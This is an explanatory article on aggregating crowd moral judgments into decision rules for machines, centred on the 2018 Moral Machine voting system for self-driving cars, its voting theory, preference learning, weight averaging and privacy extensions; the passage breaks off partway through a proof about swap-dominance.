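# Voting-based aggregation of crowd moral judgments into decision rules

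## The idea of letting models of people vote on moral dilemmas

Voting-based aggregation of moral judgments is an approach to machine ethics in which a machine facing a moral dilemma takes the option that the public would choose by vote. Nobody can poll the public when the machine must decide, so researchers collect people's judgments on many dilemmas beforehand, fit a statistical model to each person's answers, and hold the vote among the models. The approach uses methods from machine learning and from computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies algorithms for turning many people's preferences into one decision. The best-known example is a system for self-driving cars that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab presented in 2018. They built it from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

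*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) opens with an autonomous car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it hits a wall and kills its three passengers, one of them a young girl. If it swerves, it kills a male athlete and his dog, who are crossing the street on a red light. People who want to save the most lives will want the car to swerve, but those who think it worse to kill a bystander than to let passengers die will want it to stay on course. People also differ on whether the red light matters. Ethicists have debated the underlying principles for centuries without agreeing, but the car must act in a split second.

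Programming in a moral theory does not obviously help. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) describes known limits in each of the three main schools of Western moral philosophy. Rules about duties are easy to implement but rigid. Weighing consequences takes complex calculations that may go wrong. Virtue, in the sense of a trained disposition to act well, is opaque, and nobody knows what criterion to use to train it. Even to follow a rule like "don't kill", a machine must first recognise which of its movements would amount to killing. A code of rules, applied strictly, also sometimes gives an unacceptable result and sometimes fails to cover a case that its drafters did not foresee.

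Noothigattu and colleagues concluded that a machine could decide by people's aggregated opinions instead of agreed principles. They meant this as a last resort, for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

### Three proposals, 2015 to 2017

In a precursor to this idea, *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) asked how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using one gallon of gasoline. A government needs such a number to decide when to take an old car off the road. Measurement can inform the number, but they found it hard to imagine an objective fact that would determine it, and proposed a vote in which each person reports a number and society adopts the median.

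They also showed that taking the median of each judgment can produce an inconsistent set of judgments even when every voter is consistent. Suppose the first voter thinks that clearing an acre of forest is as bad as using 100 gallons of gasoline, and that a gallon is as bad as 2 bags of trash, so an acre is as bad as 200 bags. The second voter's three numbers are 300, 1 and 300, and the third's are 200, 3 and 600. The medians are 200, 2 and 300, but the first two imply that an acre is as bad as 400 bags, not 300.

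Greene and colleagues worried instead that aggregating preferences alone may produce outcomes that follow no ethical principle. They asked whether principles could enter the vote as the preferences of a "dummy agent", an extra participant who stands for morality, or needed different treatment. They leaned towards constraints, some absolute and others that good enough consequences could override. The two approaches differ greatly in practice, because one dummy vote among a million changes almost nothing, while an absolute constraint removes an option before anyone votes.

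In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) considered two general methods by which a machine could make moral decisions. The first, game theory, describes a dilemma as a tree of actions and payoffs, which leaves out things that matter morally. If a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it towards another, the two branches of the tree are mirror images, although many people think that diverting the train is wrong. The second method was machine learning. Each dilemma is described by features such as the expected number of deaths and who was at fault, people give their judgments, and a program is trained to generalise from them. When people disagree, they wrote, one could adopt the values of a particular person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or try "letting our models of multiple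 people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives".

That clause is the whole proposal; the paper gives no voting rule and no experiment. In another 2017 paper, three members of the same group listed what was missing: whose preferences should count, which voting rule the machine should use, and how to remove "bias, prejudice, and confusion" from the judgments. Conitzer (2023) later quoted that paper in a lecture, *Social Choice for Moral AI*.

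### Two reasons to hold a vote

Conitzer and colleagues argued in the 2017 paper that a vote may produce a morally better answer than any individual would give, because the mistakes peculiar to each person cancel out. They were replying to critics who had objected that a machine trained on human judgments could at best reach the human level of morality.

The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer and that each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 65 percent of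 the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further.

Errors therefore cancel only when people err in different directions. Suppose that a pedestrian's shabby clothes should count for nothing in a crash, and that five careless voters give them weights of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The average is 0, which is correct. If all five also share a prejudice against the poor that adds 3 to each weight, the weights become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the average is 3. Adding a million voters from the same society would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 3 points too high. The wording of a question can also cause shared errors. Conitzer and colleagues noted in 2017 that people can give consistently different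 answers to two descriptions of the same dilemma, so a survey that shows everyone the same wording may bias everyone's answers in the same direction.

The other reason to hold a vote is to give people who disagree a fair say. This reason doesn't require assuming that there is a correct answer. The outcome has authority because the procedure treated the participants as equals, and a losing voter can accept it without admitting to being wrong.

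The two reasons for voting have different implications for how to treat minority opinions and whether to correct errors in people's votes. If the vote is a search for the truth, a minority opinion is probably an error and the machine is right to ignore it. But if the vote is a way of sharing power, a minority that loses every time has grounds for complaint. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose using AI to help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in their moral judgments, with kidney allocation as the test case. This is clearly useful for reaching better answers, but more delicate if the aim is to give people a fair say, because somebody has to decide which of a voter's opinions are confusions.

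The early papers move between the two reasons without much comment. In 2015 Conitzer, Brill and Freeman doubted that most tradeoffs have an objectively correct value, but they hoped their procedure would prove accurate on questions that do have a correct answer, such as how much carbon dioxide a gallon of gasoline emits, because this would raise confidence in it on borderline questions. A follow-up by Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, justified a family of voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators of the truth, meaning that the rules pick the value that makes the observed votes most probable. Noothigattu and colleagues started from the absence of agreed principles and quoted the passage about mistakes washing out. If there is no correct answer, though, a mistake can only be a departure from the answer the voter would have given with more care.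 Averaging may well remove such mistakes, but it gives no reason to think that the careful answer is right.

Some researchers see this last gap as a reason to return to principles. *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* (2025), a paper on groups of interacting programs, argues for building in justified principles partly on the basis of the is-ought distinction: a fact about the world, such as what people prefer, does not establish what ought to be done. A defender of voting can answer that somebody must still choose the principles, and that people disagree about those too.

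### Counting the votes

If the car in the opening crash can also swerve to the other side and kill an elderly couple, the machine has three alternatives, where an alternative is one possible outcome of a dilemma. The alternatives are Wall, Athlete and Couple, named after what the car hits. Nineteen voters rank them from least bad to worst.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wall | Athlete | Couple |
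| 3 | Wall | Couple | Athlete |
| 6 | Athlete | Couple | Wall |
| 2 | Couple | Wall | Athlete |
| 4 | Couple | Athlete | Wall |

The table is a preference profile, which gives the share of voters who hold each possible ranking. A voting rule maps a profile to a winner, or to several if there is a tie. Three rules recur in this literature.

Plurality picks the alternative with the most first places. Wall has 7, Athlete and Couple have 6 each, so the car hits the wall.

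The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it on each ballot. With three alternatives, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1. Wall gets 16 points, Athlete 20 and Couple 21, so the car hits the couple.

Copeland's rule compares the alternatives two at a time and counts how many others each one beats by a majority. Athlete beats both Wall and Couple by 10 votes to 9, and Couple beats Wall by 12 to 7. Athlete has two victories, Couple one and Wall none, so the car hits the athlete.

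So nineteen people with fixed opinions sentence three different parties to death, depending on how somebody counts. To choose between rules, theorists state properties that a reasonable rule should have. Three of them matter for what follows:

- **Anonymity:** the result depends only on how many voters hold each ranking, and stays the same if two voters exchange ballots. A rule that gives experts double votes violates it.
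- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all alternatives alike, so that if every voter exchanges Wall and Couple on the ballot, the result exchanges them too. "Stay in lane unless two thirds of the voters want to swerve" violates it.
- **Monotonicity:** if some voters move a winning alternative up in their rankings and change nothing else, it still wins, and no loser becomes a winner. In the election above, if the two voters in the fourth row move Wall to the top, Wall has 9 first places and still wins under plurality.

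Neutrality has a moral drawback, although both it and anonymity sound fair. Courts presume innocence, which is a deliberate bias towards one verdict, and a person who thinks that killing is worse than letting die may want a similar bias towards inaction. A neutral rule cannot include this bias, so it can come only from the voters, and only if they learn which option is passive.

The economist Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, is anonymous and neutral, and responds positively to votes, meaning that added support never hurts an alternative and always breaks a tie in its favour. But with three alternatives, Noothigattu and colleagues point out that several rules are anonymous, neutral and monotonic, including plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule.

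Majority votes between pairs of options are not a reliable fallback either, because they can form a cycle. Suppose that a third of the voters rank Wall over Athlete over Couple, a third Athlete over Couple over Wall, and a third Couple over Wall over Athlete. Two thirds then prefer Wall to Athlete, two thirds prefer Athlete to Couple, and two thirds prefer Couple to Wall. Condorcet also discovered this kind of majority cycle. If two successive votes decided what the car hits, the programmer could determine the result by choosing which option to hold back for the second vote. For example, if Wall and Athlete go first, Wall wins and then loses to Couple, but if Athlete and Couple go first, Athlete wins and then loses to Wall.

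In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more alternatives can always produce a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two alternatives solely by how voters rank those two, and it lets no single voter dictate the result. The Borda count fails the second condition.

In the election with nineteen voters, for example, Couple wins the Borda count and Wall comes last. If Wall is then removed because the car turns out to have room to miss it, Athlete beats Couple by 10 to 9. The car now hits someone else, even though no voter has changed their opinion about the athlete or the couple.

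### Predicting a ballot from features

Voting requires ballots, and no one has cast any for a new dilemma. Greene and colleagues observed that ordinary elections have many voters and a few candidates, while AI settings often have a vast number of candidates, each a combination of features, and incomplete information about voters' preferences. No one will ever have ranked the exact outcomes that a given car faces, so the machine has to infer how each person would have ranked them from how that person judged other cases.

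The usual tool is a random-utility model, which treats a choice as the result of a score plus chance. The model describes each alternative as a list of numbers, its features, and gives each voter a weight vector, β, with one number for how much each feature counts for that voter. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the alternative's score, or mode utility. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) describes the basic version, in which the voter simply prefers the alternative with the higher score.

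A voter might score each human death at −0.3, with a further −0.2 if the victim is a child, and a dog's death at −0.1. If a victim was crossing on red, the voter adds 0.1. Wall has three deaths, including the girl's, so it scores −1.1. Athlete scores −0.3, since the dog and the red light offset each other. Couple has two deaths, both of people crossing legally, so it scores −0.6.

Real people are less regular than this. They hesitate, misread the picture or respond to something that the features leave out. The model therefore adds a random amount to each score before comparing them. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which the 2018 system uses, these amounts are independent draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance ½. The difference between two draws then has variance 1, and the probability that the voter prefers alternative a to alternative b is

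P(a over b) = Φ(β·a − β·b),

where β·a is the score of a, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Our voter's scores for Athlete and Wall differ by 0.8, and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model expects the voter to choose Athlete over Wall 79 times in 100. Between Athlete and Couple the gap is only 0.3 and the figure falls to 62. Equal scores would give 50.

The same method also produces whole ballots, since adding a newly drawn random amount to each of the three scores and sorting the totals gives one ranking. Repeating this many times shows how probable each of the six possible rankings is for this voter, and a voting rule can treat those probabilities as fractions of a ballot.

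A weighted sum gives each feature the same effect whatever the others are, so it cannot represent a voter who cares about the red light only when no child is involved, unless someone adds a feature for that combination. The choice of features can also change the outcome, as Conitzer and colleagues showed in 2015, so whoever draws up the list has some power over the decision. Suppose everyone agrees that a unit of gasoline contributes one unit to global warming and one to energy dependence. In units of trash, the first voter rates the two harms at 2 and 1, the second at 1 and 2, and the third at 1 and 1. The median for each harm is 1, which makes a unit of gasoline as bad as 2 units of trash. If the voters had judged gasoline as a whole, their figures would have been 3, 3 and 2, with a median of 3. Averages avoid this problem, since they give 8/3 either way, but they let a single extreme voter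 pull the result.

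## How the 2018 system learns each voter's preferences and averages them

The system by Noothigattu and colleagues fits a weight vector to each voter's answers, averages the 1.3 million vectors, and stores only the average in the car. When no technical or legal options remain, the car scores each alternative with the averaged weights and chooses the highest-scoring one.

### The Moral Machine data

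The answers come from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, each of which kills a different group of characters. The visitor picks the outcome they would want the car to choose, so each answer is a pairwise comparison. A session has 13 of these dilemmas. The dataset has 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, an average of 14 each, or about one session per person. *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites a larger total for the whole site, 39.61 million decisions by 4 million people in 233 countries and territories.

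*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, who worked on both the website and the 2018 system, said the website was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues give the same account, and write that their project began when they realised the data could also be used to automate decisions. Visitors could therefore hardly have known that their answers would be used as votes, and some might have taken more care if they had.

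Software generated the dilemmas. In some, the two groups differ in a single respect, for example elderly people on one side and young people on the other. In others, both groups are random mixtures. Noothigattu and colleagues represented each outcome with 22 numerical features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another records whether they were crossing legally, crossing illegally, or neither. The other 20 count the victims of each character type, such as woman, pregnant woman, male athlete, female doctor and dog.

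One dilemma on the site, for instance, sets pedestrians crossing on green, including a female doctor and a cat, against five passengers: a woman, a male executive, an elderly man, an elderly woman and a girl. The description of the passengers' deaths has a 1 for each of these five types and a 0 for the other 15. The researchers also added a 23rd feature, the total number of characters, which is 5 here. This head count is redundant in a weighted sum, because adding 0.1 to its weight changes every score by the same amount as adding 0.1 to all 20 character weights.

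Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help decide who lives and who dies. The website varied these attributes on purpose. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists nine attributes that the dilemmas test, including gender, physical fitness and social status. The 2018 system has no single weight for gender. It has separate weights for types like male athlete and female doctor, so to remove gender, a programmer would have to merge the male and female versions of each type, though the pregnant woman type has no male version.

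The list also leaves out the probability and degree of harm. The dilemmas treat every death as certain, whereas a real car might have to choose between a 5 percent chance of killing a cyclist and a 60 percent chance of breaking a passenger's leg. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They expect the choice of features to be a major issue for any system of this kind, though they regard at least some of their system's limitations as faults of a proof of concept, not of the approach.

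The features also omit whether the car stays on course or swerves, although this is one of the nine attributes the website varied. A voter with a bias towards inaction could see which outcome required a swerve and choose accordingly. But the voter's model has no weight for this bias, so the system cannot reproduce it even if most voters share it.

### Fitting a weight vector to each voter

The learning step treats each voter separately. Let X₁ be the alternative that the voter chose in the first comparison and Z₁ the one that the voter rejected, and so on up to Xₙ and Zₙ. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the voter chooses X₁ over Z₁ with probability Φ(β·X₁ − β·Z₁). Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of all n answers together, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

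L(β) = log Φ(β·(X₁ − Z₁)) + … + log Φ(β·(Xₙ − Zₙ)).

Noothigattu and colleagues choose the β that maximizes this log-likelihood, that is, the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

Suppose deaths are the only feature, and a voter has judged three dilemmas in which one outcome kills one more person than the other. The voter chose the outcome with fewer deaths twice and the one with more deaths once. If each death lowers the score by w, the log-likelihood is 2 log Φ(w) + log Φ(−w). It is largest when Φ(w) is 2/3, the fraction of dilemmas in which the voter chose fewer deaths. That gives w = 0.43, so the weight on deaths is −0.43.

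With 23 weights, nobody can solve the problem by hand, so software searches for the maximum by moving β step by step in whatever direction increases L. The search can't get stuck on a minor peak because L is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. The graph of log Φ(t) rises steeply while t is far below zero and flattens as t grows, so log Φ is concave. Replacing t with β·(X − Z) keeps it concave because β·(X − Z) is a weighted sum and adds no curvature. L is a sum of these concave functions, so it is concave too. This makes it practical to fit weights for 1.3 million voters.

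However, the log-likelihood may have no maximum, as Wang and colleagues point out for a voter who always chose the alternative with the larger numbers. In the example above, if the voter had chosen fewer deaths all three times, the log-likelihood would be 3 log Φ(w), which keeps rising as w grows, so no finite weight is best. The same happens whenever some weight vector scores each alternative the voter chose above the one they rejected, because doubling that vector makes every answer more probable.

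For most voters in the Moral Machine data, some weight vector probably fits all their answers perfectly. With 13 answers and 23 weights, one exists whenever none of the 13 differences X − Z is a linear combination of the others. The weights the software returns then depend partly on its settings, such as the maximum number of steps, and not only on the voter. Wang and colleagues fixed this by requiring the absolute values of a voter's weights to add up to at most a fixed number B. The 2018 paper describes no such limit. Because the system then averages the weights across voters, a voter whose weights are ten times as large has ten times as much influence on the result.

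Having so few answers also limits how accurately the weights can describe each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons may be too few and that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but they believe much of this noise cancels out when the system combines the voters.

### Averaging the voters offline

With a model of each voter, the system could simulate an election for every dilemma by averaging the ranking probabilities of all voter models into a mean profile and applying a voting rule to it. Noothigattu and colleagues treat this as the ideal, but they consider it impossible to combine information from millions of voters in the split second a car has to decide. They therefore combine the voter models in advance into a single summary model, which is again a Thurstone-Mosteller model with one weight vector.

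The summary model should produce a profile as close as possible to the mean profile. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute the weight vector that achieves this, because there is no explicit formula for the probability that a Thurstone-Mosteller model assigns to a whole ranking. They instead looked for the weight vector that best reproduces the voters' average utility for each alternative, where utility means the score after the model has added its random noise.

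Their Proposition 5.1 gives the answer: the plain average of the voters' weight vectors, β̄. The proof is short. Take any alternative x. Voter i's utility for x is normally distributed around β_i·x with variance ½, so the average utility of N voters is normally distributed around β̄·x with variance 1/(2N). A summary model with weights β gives x a utility that is normally distributed around β·x with variance ½. To measure how badly the second distribution stands in for the first, the proof uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the information lost when one distribution replaces another. It works out as

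a constant + (β̄·x − β·x)².

The constant doesn't depend on β, and the square is zero when β equals β̄. This holds for every x, so the same weight vector is best for all alternatives.

This result is weaker than the system needs. The proposition identifies the best summary of the average utilities, considering one alternative at a time. But a ballot depends on how each voter compares alternatives, and the proposition does not imply that the summary model's ballots resemble the voters' ballots.

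At run time, the system picks the alternative with the highest score, which takes only 69 multiplications when there are three alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues used a relation between alternatives that they call swap-dominance to prove that the Borda count, plurality and most other common voting rules would accept this alternative as a winner if applied to the summary model's profile.

The time constraint is less severe for the Borda count than the paper suggests. A voter model's expected Borda points for an alternative a are the sum of the probabilities that the voter ranks a above each of the others, and each probability is a single value of Φ. An exact Borda count over the mean profile therefore requires no whole rankings. With three alternatives and 1.3 million voters, it requires about 4 million values of Φ, which a modern processor can compute in a fraction of a second. A random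 sample of ten thousand voters would take far less time. Speed alone is therefore not a strong reason to average the weights, so it matters whether averaging changes the decisions.

### Strong preferences against majorities

Averaging the voters' weights can change which alternative wins. Suppose that two voters each score alternative *a* higher than alternative *b* by 1, and a third voter scores *b* higher than *a* by 3. The first two voters each choose *a* with probability Φ(1), about 84 percent, and the third chooses *a* with probability Φ(−3), about 0.1 percent. The mean profile averages these probabilities, which gives *a* about 56 percent, so *a* wins. The summary model averages the weights instead, so *a*'s score minus *b*'s is (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or −1/3. Under that model *b* wins, and the probability of choosing *a* is only Φ(−1/3), about 37 percent.

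The table compares this case with two others. A positive gap means that a voter scores a higher than b.

| The three voters' gaps | Voters who prefer a | Share for a in the mean profile | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 2 of 3 | 61% | +0.33 |
| 1, 1, −3 | 2 of 3 | 56% | −0.33 |
| 0.1, 0.1, −1 | 2 of 3 | 41% | −0.27 |

In the last row, even the mean profile goes against the majority, because voters who are nearly indifferent split their ballots almost evenly. But no voter can count for more than one ballot in the mean profile. If the third voter in the middle row preferred b by 30 instead of 3, the share for a would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the average gap would fall from −0.33 to −9.33. With averaged weights, that one voter could outvote 29 people who prefer a by 1.

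Whether this is a defect depends on what the vote is for. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat each voter's score as a measure of how well the voter fares, and prove that always following the averaged weights then maximises the total welfare of all voters. In the example, choosing b instead of tossing a coin lowers the first two voters' scores by half a point each and raises the third voter's by one and a half points, so the total rises by half a point. A majority vote ignores how much each side has at stake. To support adding up voters' welfare, the paper cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem states that if a society's preferences obey the usual axioms for decisions under risk, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must take the form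 of a weighted sum of individual utilities.

In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the gaps measure how consistently a voter chooses, but this defence requires them to measure how much the voter cares. A gap of 3 means that the voter would choose b about 999 times in 1,000, and a gap of 1 means that the voter would choose a about 84 times in 100. Consistent voters therefore get more weight. A visitor who always saves the women without much thought gets a very large gap between men and women, while one who agonises over every dilemma and sometimes changes their mind gets small gaps. It isn't clear why the first visitor should count for more.

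Noothigattu and colleagues raised a similar objection to a parallel system for kidney exchange. They wrote that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. But they also treat the probabilities of people's choices as amounts of value when they average their own weight vectors.

Scaling every weight vector to length 1 would remove the advantage of consistent voters. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) does this. It calls averaging the default way to combine voters' decision rules, cites the 2018 system as an example, and compares averaging with the Borda count and three other methods on 137 weight vectors from the Moral Machine data. Averaging and the Borda count scored the same on a measure based on how often the collective ranking agrees with the voter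 it serves worst, because the 137 vectors point in similar directions. The angle between two of them is 21 degrees on average and 54 at most, where opposite opinions would be 180 degrees apart.

These vectors probably describe countries rather than individuals. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also has 137 Moral Machine voters, each of them a country with one weight vector fitted to its inhabitants' pooled answers. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and countries whose model fits less than half of the answers. Pooling gives each voter enough data, but it also averages out disagreement within a country before the methods are compared. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to individual participants and found that people in the Moral Machine data differ in the direction of their preferences, whereas people in data on kidney allocation and food donations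 differ mostly in strength.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also studied a procedure that draws one voter at random and lets that voter's preferences decide. In the worst case, when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, it achieves almost none of the total possible welfare. They report that in their four datasets, one of which comes from Moral Machine, this pattern does not generally arise and the procedure loses only a limited part of the possible welfare. If so, dilemmas like the one with the three voters should be uncommon in practice.

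### Testing the summary model

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often the summary model and the mean profile lead to the same decision, first with simulated voters. For each of ten features, they drew a typical weight at random between −1 and 1, then drew each voter's weights from a normal distribution around these typical values. For each dilemma, which had five alternatives, they estimated the mean profile by drawing many random rankings from every voter's model. They then applied the Borda count to the mean profile and checked whether the summary model's averaged weights gave the same winner. Agreement rose with the number of voters and reached 93.9 percent. It reached 96.2 percent with three alternatives instead of five, and 94.7 percent with 20 features instead of ten.

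They called the small loss surprising, but the way they drew the voters explains much of it. The invented voters form a symmetrical cloud around one typical weight vector m, without a faction of people who feel strongly about something that leaves the rest indifferent. Suppose that there are only two alternatives, whose features differ by v, and very many voters. The voters' gaps then follow a normal distribution with mean m·v and variance |v|², where |v| is the length of v. Adding the model's own noise gives the share of the mean profile that prefers the first alternative:

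Φ(m·v / √(1 + |v|²)).

This share exceeds one half exactly when m·v is positive, which is also when the averaged weights choose the first alternative. With two alternatives, the methods could therefore disagree only because of chance differences among a limited number of voters. With three or five alternatives, they can still disagree because the Borda count adds up the sizes of these shares, while the choice made by the averaged weights depends only on m. The simulation therefore tested how the methods handle more alternatives and could reveal little about strong minorities.

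The test with real data is more informative because the preferences of the 1.3 million voters were not designed to be symmetrically distributed. Computing the whole profile of every voter would have taken too long, so the researchers sampled it. They picked a voter at random, drew one ranking from that voter's model, and repeated this many times. They then compared the Borda winner of the sampled rankings with the choice of the averaged weights on 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of cases with two alternatives, and the rate fell gradually to 95.1 percent with ten.

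With two alternatives, the shortcut changed the decision in about 1 dilemma in 55, and some of these differences may be due to the sampling, which can get a very close vote wrong. But this rate covers both easy and hard dilemmas. If one outcome kills five people and the other kills a cat, almost any method will choose the second. The disagreements are probably concentrated in dilemmas where voters are closely divided or one side feels more strongly, which are the ones where people would most want to know that the vote was counted properly.

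The tests also compare the averaged weights only with the voter models, not with people. The figure of 98.2 percent therefore does not mean that the public would approve of 98.2 percent of the car's decisions, or that 1.3 million people would vote as the system predicts. If a programming error had swapped the weights for dogs and female doctors in every voter's model, the mean profile and the averaged weights would contain the same mistake and would probably still agree about as often. Noothigattu and colleagues state that they could not test the learning step on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows which alternative the real voters would have chosen together. Their claim that the system can arguably make "credible decisions" therefore depends on how well a dozen answers describe a person, which these tests do not measure.

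### Several summary models instead of one

Noothigattu and colleagues suggested that a mixture of several summary models might come closer to the mean profile than a single one. Each model would represent a group of similar voters and be weighted by the group's size. In the example with three voters, two models are enough. A model with a gap of 1 represents two thirds of the voters, and a model with a gap of −3 represents the remaining third. Together they give a share of 56 percent to a, exactly as the mean profile does, so a wins. A designer could choose any number of models from one, which gives the 2018 system, to one per voter, which gives the mean profile itself.

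The researchers did not test a mixture of models, and they named two obstacles. A mixture would need a good algorithm for sorting millions of voters into groups and fitting a model to each. It would also need another method of counting the votes, because the theorem that lets the car choose the option with the highest score applies to a single Thurstone-Mosteller model. They wondered whether a seemingly mild gain in accuracy would be worth a large loss of speed.

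### Keeping the votes secret

A voter's answers about whom to kill are sensitive, and a model trained on them can reveal them. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on a face-recognition model that reconstructed an image close to the face of someone whose photographs were in the training data. They therefore built a version of the 2018 system that satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a published result can reveal about any one participant. If two datasets differ only in one voter's answers, the standard requires that no result be more than e^ε times as probable with one dataset as with the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The probabilities may differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1.

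To meet the standard, the system adds enough random noise to the averaged weights to hide the effect of any single voter. Because the size of each voter's weights is limited to B, replacing all of one voter's answers can change that voter's weights by at most 2B in total, and the average of N voters by at most 2B/N. Wang and colleagues draw the noise for each averaged weight from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a typical size of 2B/(Nε). Hiding a single answer takes the same amount of noise, because one answer can be enough to swing a voter's weights from one extreme to the other.

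This works if the voters trust the organisation that computes the average. If they don't, each voter can choose their own ε and add noise to their own weights before submitting them. But the noise must then hide a voter's entire set of weights instead of their small contribution to an average, so its typical size rises to 2B/ε. With B = 2, ε = 1 and 200 voters, noise added to the average has a typical size of 0.02. Noise added by each voter has a typical size of 4, and averaging over 200 voters still leaves an error of about 0.4 in each weight. The absolute values of the 23 true weights add up to at most 2, so this error is larger than most of the weights.

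Wang and colleagues therefore developed a third method for voters who do not trust the organisation. It replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic approximation and adds noise to that function before maximising it. This gives more accurate weights, but it protects only each single answer, not a voter's whole record.

Wang and colleagues tested all three methods on 200 Moral Machine voters with 13 answers each, and measured how often the noisy weights led to the same decision as the noiseless ones. Adding noise to the average did best, and adding it to each voter's weights did worst. The other two methods kept more than 80 percent accuracy relative to the unprotected system when ε was above 0.3, and more than 90 percent when it was above 1. Wang and colleagues report 98.2 percent accuracy for the unprotected system on these 200 voters. Noothigattu and colleagues had obtained the same figure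 for all 1.3 million voters with two alternatives, so it may not be an independent measurement.

The losses should be much smaller at the full scale of 1.3 million voters. With B = 2 and ε = 1, noise in the average would have a typical size of 0.000003. Even if each voter added their own noise, the error in each averaged weight would be about 0.005.

The limit B also reduces the influence of voters with extreme weights. If two alternatives differ by at most 1 in every feature, then with B = 2 no voter can prefer one to the other by more than 2. The third voter in the example, who preferred b by 3, could then at most force a tie.

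## Why most voting rules give the same answer in the 2018 system

To make a decision, the car in the 2018 system compares a few scores without counting any votes. Noothigattu and colleagues still call the result a vote because they proved that nearly every common voting rule, applied to the summary model's preference profile, would make the highest-scoring alternative a winner.

The proof avoids two problems. The first is that voting rules can disagree. Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule each sent the car into a different party when applied to 19 voters' rankings of Wall, Athlete and Couple, so a designer who chooses one rule has to defend it against the others. The second is the size of a profile. To apply a voting rule directly, the car would have to work out the share of voters who hold each possible ranking, and the number of rankings grows from 6 for three alternatives to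 3,628,800 for ten. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that their theorems make both problems "moot".

### Swap-dominance

Suppose 60 voters rank the three alternatives from least bad to worst. Each row of the table shows a ranking that places Athlete above Couple next to the same ranking with those two swapped.

| Athlete above Couple | Voters | Athlete and Couple exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
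| Athlete, Couple, Wall | 20 | Couple, Athlete, Wall | 15 |
| Athlete, Wall, Couple | 10 | Couple, Wall, Athlete | 5 |
| Wall, Athlete, Couple | 6 | Wall, Couple, Athlete | 4 |

An alternative a swap-dominates an alternative b if each ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. Athlete swap-dominates Couple because in every row the number on the left is at least as large as the number on the right. If we pair the six rankings differently, we see that Couple swap-dominates Wall (20 against 10, 15 against 6, and 5 against 4) and so does Athlete (20 against 4, 10 against 6, and 15 against 5).

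Swap-dominance requires much more than a majority. If the 6 and the 4 in the last row changed places, voters would still prefer Athlete to Couple by 34 to 26, but Athlete would no longer swap-dominate Couple. Among the 19 voters from the earlier election, no alternative swap-dominates any other. For example, six of them rank Athlete over Couple over Wall and four rank Couple over Athlete over Wall, which favours Athlete. But two rank Couple over Wall over Athlete and nobody ranks Athlete over Wall over Couple, which favours Couple.

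### Why reasonable rules respect swap-dominance

A rule respects swap-dominance if, whenever a swap-dominates b and b wins, a wins too. Lemma 4.4 of the 2018 paper states that every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule respects swap-dominance. The proof transforms a profile, one ballot at a time, into the same profile with a and b swapped.

Suppose such a rule picked Couple but not Athlete in the election with 60 voters. The ranking on the left has 5 more voters than the one on the right in the first row of the table, 5 more in the second and 2 more in the third. These 12 surplus voters change their ballots in two steps.

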